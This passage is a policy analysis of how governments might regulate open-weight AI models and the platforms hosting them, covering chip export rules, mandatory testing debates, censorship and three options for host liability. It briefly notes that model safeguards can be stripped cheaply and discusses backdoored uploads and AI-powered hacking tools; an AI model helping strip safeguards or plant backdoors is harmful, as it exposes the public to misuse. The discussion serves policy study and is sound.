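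The chip rule is binding, but it concerns who uses the computers, not which models a platform hosts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around limits on buying chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

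The rule therefore mainly targets cases such as a cloud company renting a thousand H100s to Alibaba, not an American host running Qwen for American customers. The cloud company would have to know who its customer's parent company is. The rule also deletes an export category that officials created for some model weights in January 2025 but never enforced.

The government has acted much faster against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order shows that the government can already shut down hosted models with little warning, and that the effects can go well beyond the people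 it wants to exclude, though an order like this can't recall published weights.

### How far should openness go?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, told a congressional committee in 2023 that open models spread the gains from AI to small companies and that outsiders can examine them. In the 2026 letter it signed, Hugging Face also argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers'. Its own use of GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in supports the claim about defenders.

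Amodei agrees that open models widen access and help competition, but disputes that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. If a model helped someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, a vaccine might still take years to develop and distribute. Letting more people study the model wouldn't shorten the time needed to vaccinate a population.

There is also recent evidence that the risk of misuse is real. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five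 months earlier. These examples support testing capable models before release, but they don't show that a repository should do the testing.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes mandatory testing. Fortune (2026) quotes him as warning that "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the US against China. Sacks also suspects that leading companies want rules their smaller competitors can't meet. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. That would address much of the concern about small developers, but not the concern about competition with China. Amodei himself says that testing would need to be global to be effective.

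A test of an open-weight model would also have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. The House committees put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars in computing. The developer would have to test what the model could do once it stopped refusing dangerous requests, because testing only whether it refused would reveal little about what people could do with it a week after release.

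Other people worry more about censorship. A government that could delay models for safety reasons might also delay those used to criticise it, and a platform could do the same to please a government or an owner. The removal of the singing models of Xi Jinping shows that this concern is reasonable. But leaving the decision to platforms doesn't avoid censorship either. Civitai's ban followed pressure from payment companies, which don't have to explain their decisions to its users. A law that required platforms to give reasons and allow an independent appeal could make removals less arbitrary, provided the penalty for leaving something up wasn't much heavier than the penalty for wrongly taking it down.

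Partnership on AI's recommendations, described earlier, divide the work among everyone who handles a model, so a repository wouldn't have to supervise conversations it can't see. But the recommendations are voluntary, and a host that follows them may lose users to one that doesn't.

Even people who want stricter rules for Chinese models disagree about how far to go. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for testing them and restricting some uses, while another article on the same site argues for regulating them without a ban. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would give open weights legal protection from liability. A safe harbour that depended on reasonable precautions could encourage good practice without requiring approval for every release.

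### Three ways to regulate hosts

A government could encourage voluntary standards, require platforms to act on notices, or require them to check models before publishing. The table compares the likely effects.

| | Voluntary standards | Duty to act on notice | Duty to check before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Platforms that take part | Platforms, and the people who find and report problems | Platforms, which may charge uploaders |
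| Who can appeal | Whoever the platform allows | Uploaders and complainants, if the law provides for it | Uploaders whose models are held back |
| What small platforms would do | Ignore the standards or copy larger platforms | Cope if notices are few, or remove whatever people report | Buy checks, close, or block the country |
| Would uploads move abroad? | Few would | Some disputed models would | Many could, including harmless ones |

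Voluntary standards cost the least and can change quickly when attackers change their methods. Most of what platforms do to police models is already voluntary, including Hugging Face's malware scanning. But the worst platforms can ignore voluntary standards. A government could encourage hosts to follow them by buying only from those that do, though this probably wouldn't influence sites for making fake nudes, which are unlikely to want government contracts.

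A duty to act on notice leaves much of the work of finding problems to victims and researchers, which is unfair to a woman who has to search for models of herself. But the platform's workload stays manageable. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 6,600 repositories created on Hugging Face each day drew a valid notice, staff would have about seven new cases a day and could spend an hour on each. Small platforms could share reviewers. They would also need protection from mass complaints, because removing everything reported is easier than investigating it.

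Checking everything before publication would be far more expensive. Ten minutes of human review for each of those 6,600 repositories would take 1,100 hours a day, or about 140 people on eight-hour shifts. Automated scanning for malicious code costs much less, but any legal duty to scan would have to allow for false alarms. A law that also required a clean result from a backdoor test would either stop legitimate releases or encourage the use of tests that prove very little.

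An appeal is less useful when a platform rejects a model before publishing it, because often only the uploader knows about the rejection. After a takedown, other users can notice the removal and may complain, as they did about youtube-dl. If the law requires platforms to check models before publishing them, it should therefore also set a deadline for the platform to publish the model or explain its refusal.

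Where uploads would go depends on what the law covers. People who upload uncensored models could leave easily, because sites such as ModelScope and OpenCSG already host copies of many of these models. A company that depends on American or European customers has more to lose from moving. A government could reduce the incentive to leave by applying the same duty to foreign platforms that serve its residents, but a small foreign site might block those residents instead, as Civitai did in Britain.

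The best case for new legislation is probably for a broader duty to act on notice. The duty could cover malicious code, backdoors that a second person has reproduced, and models clearly made for sexual abuse. Platforms would have to give the uploader reasons and a chance to appeal. The duty shouldn't cover uncensored models in general, because a platform can't tell from a notice whether the next user will use the model to write fiction or to blackmail someone.

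For the few most capable new models, it makes more sense to require testing from developers than from repositories, because developers have the expertise and can test a model before releasing its weights. The law could then require repositories only to check that the developer had published its results. Hobbyists uploading small models would be unaffected. But if a Chinese developer refused to test its model and published it on ModelScope, an American repository could only decline to host a copy.
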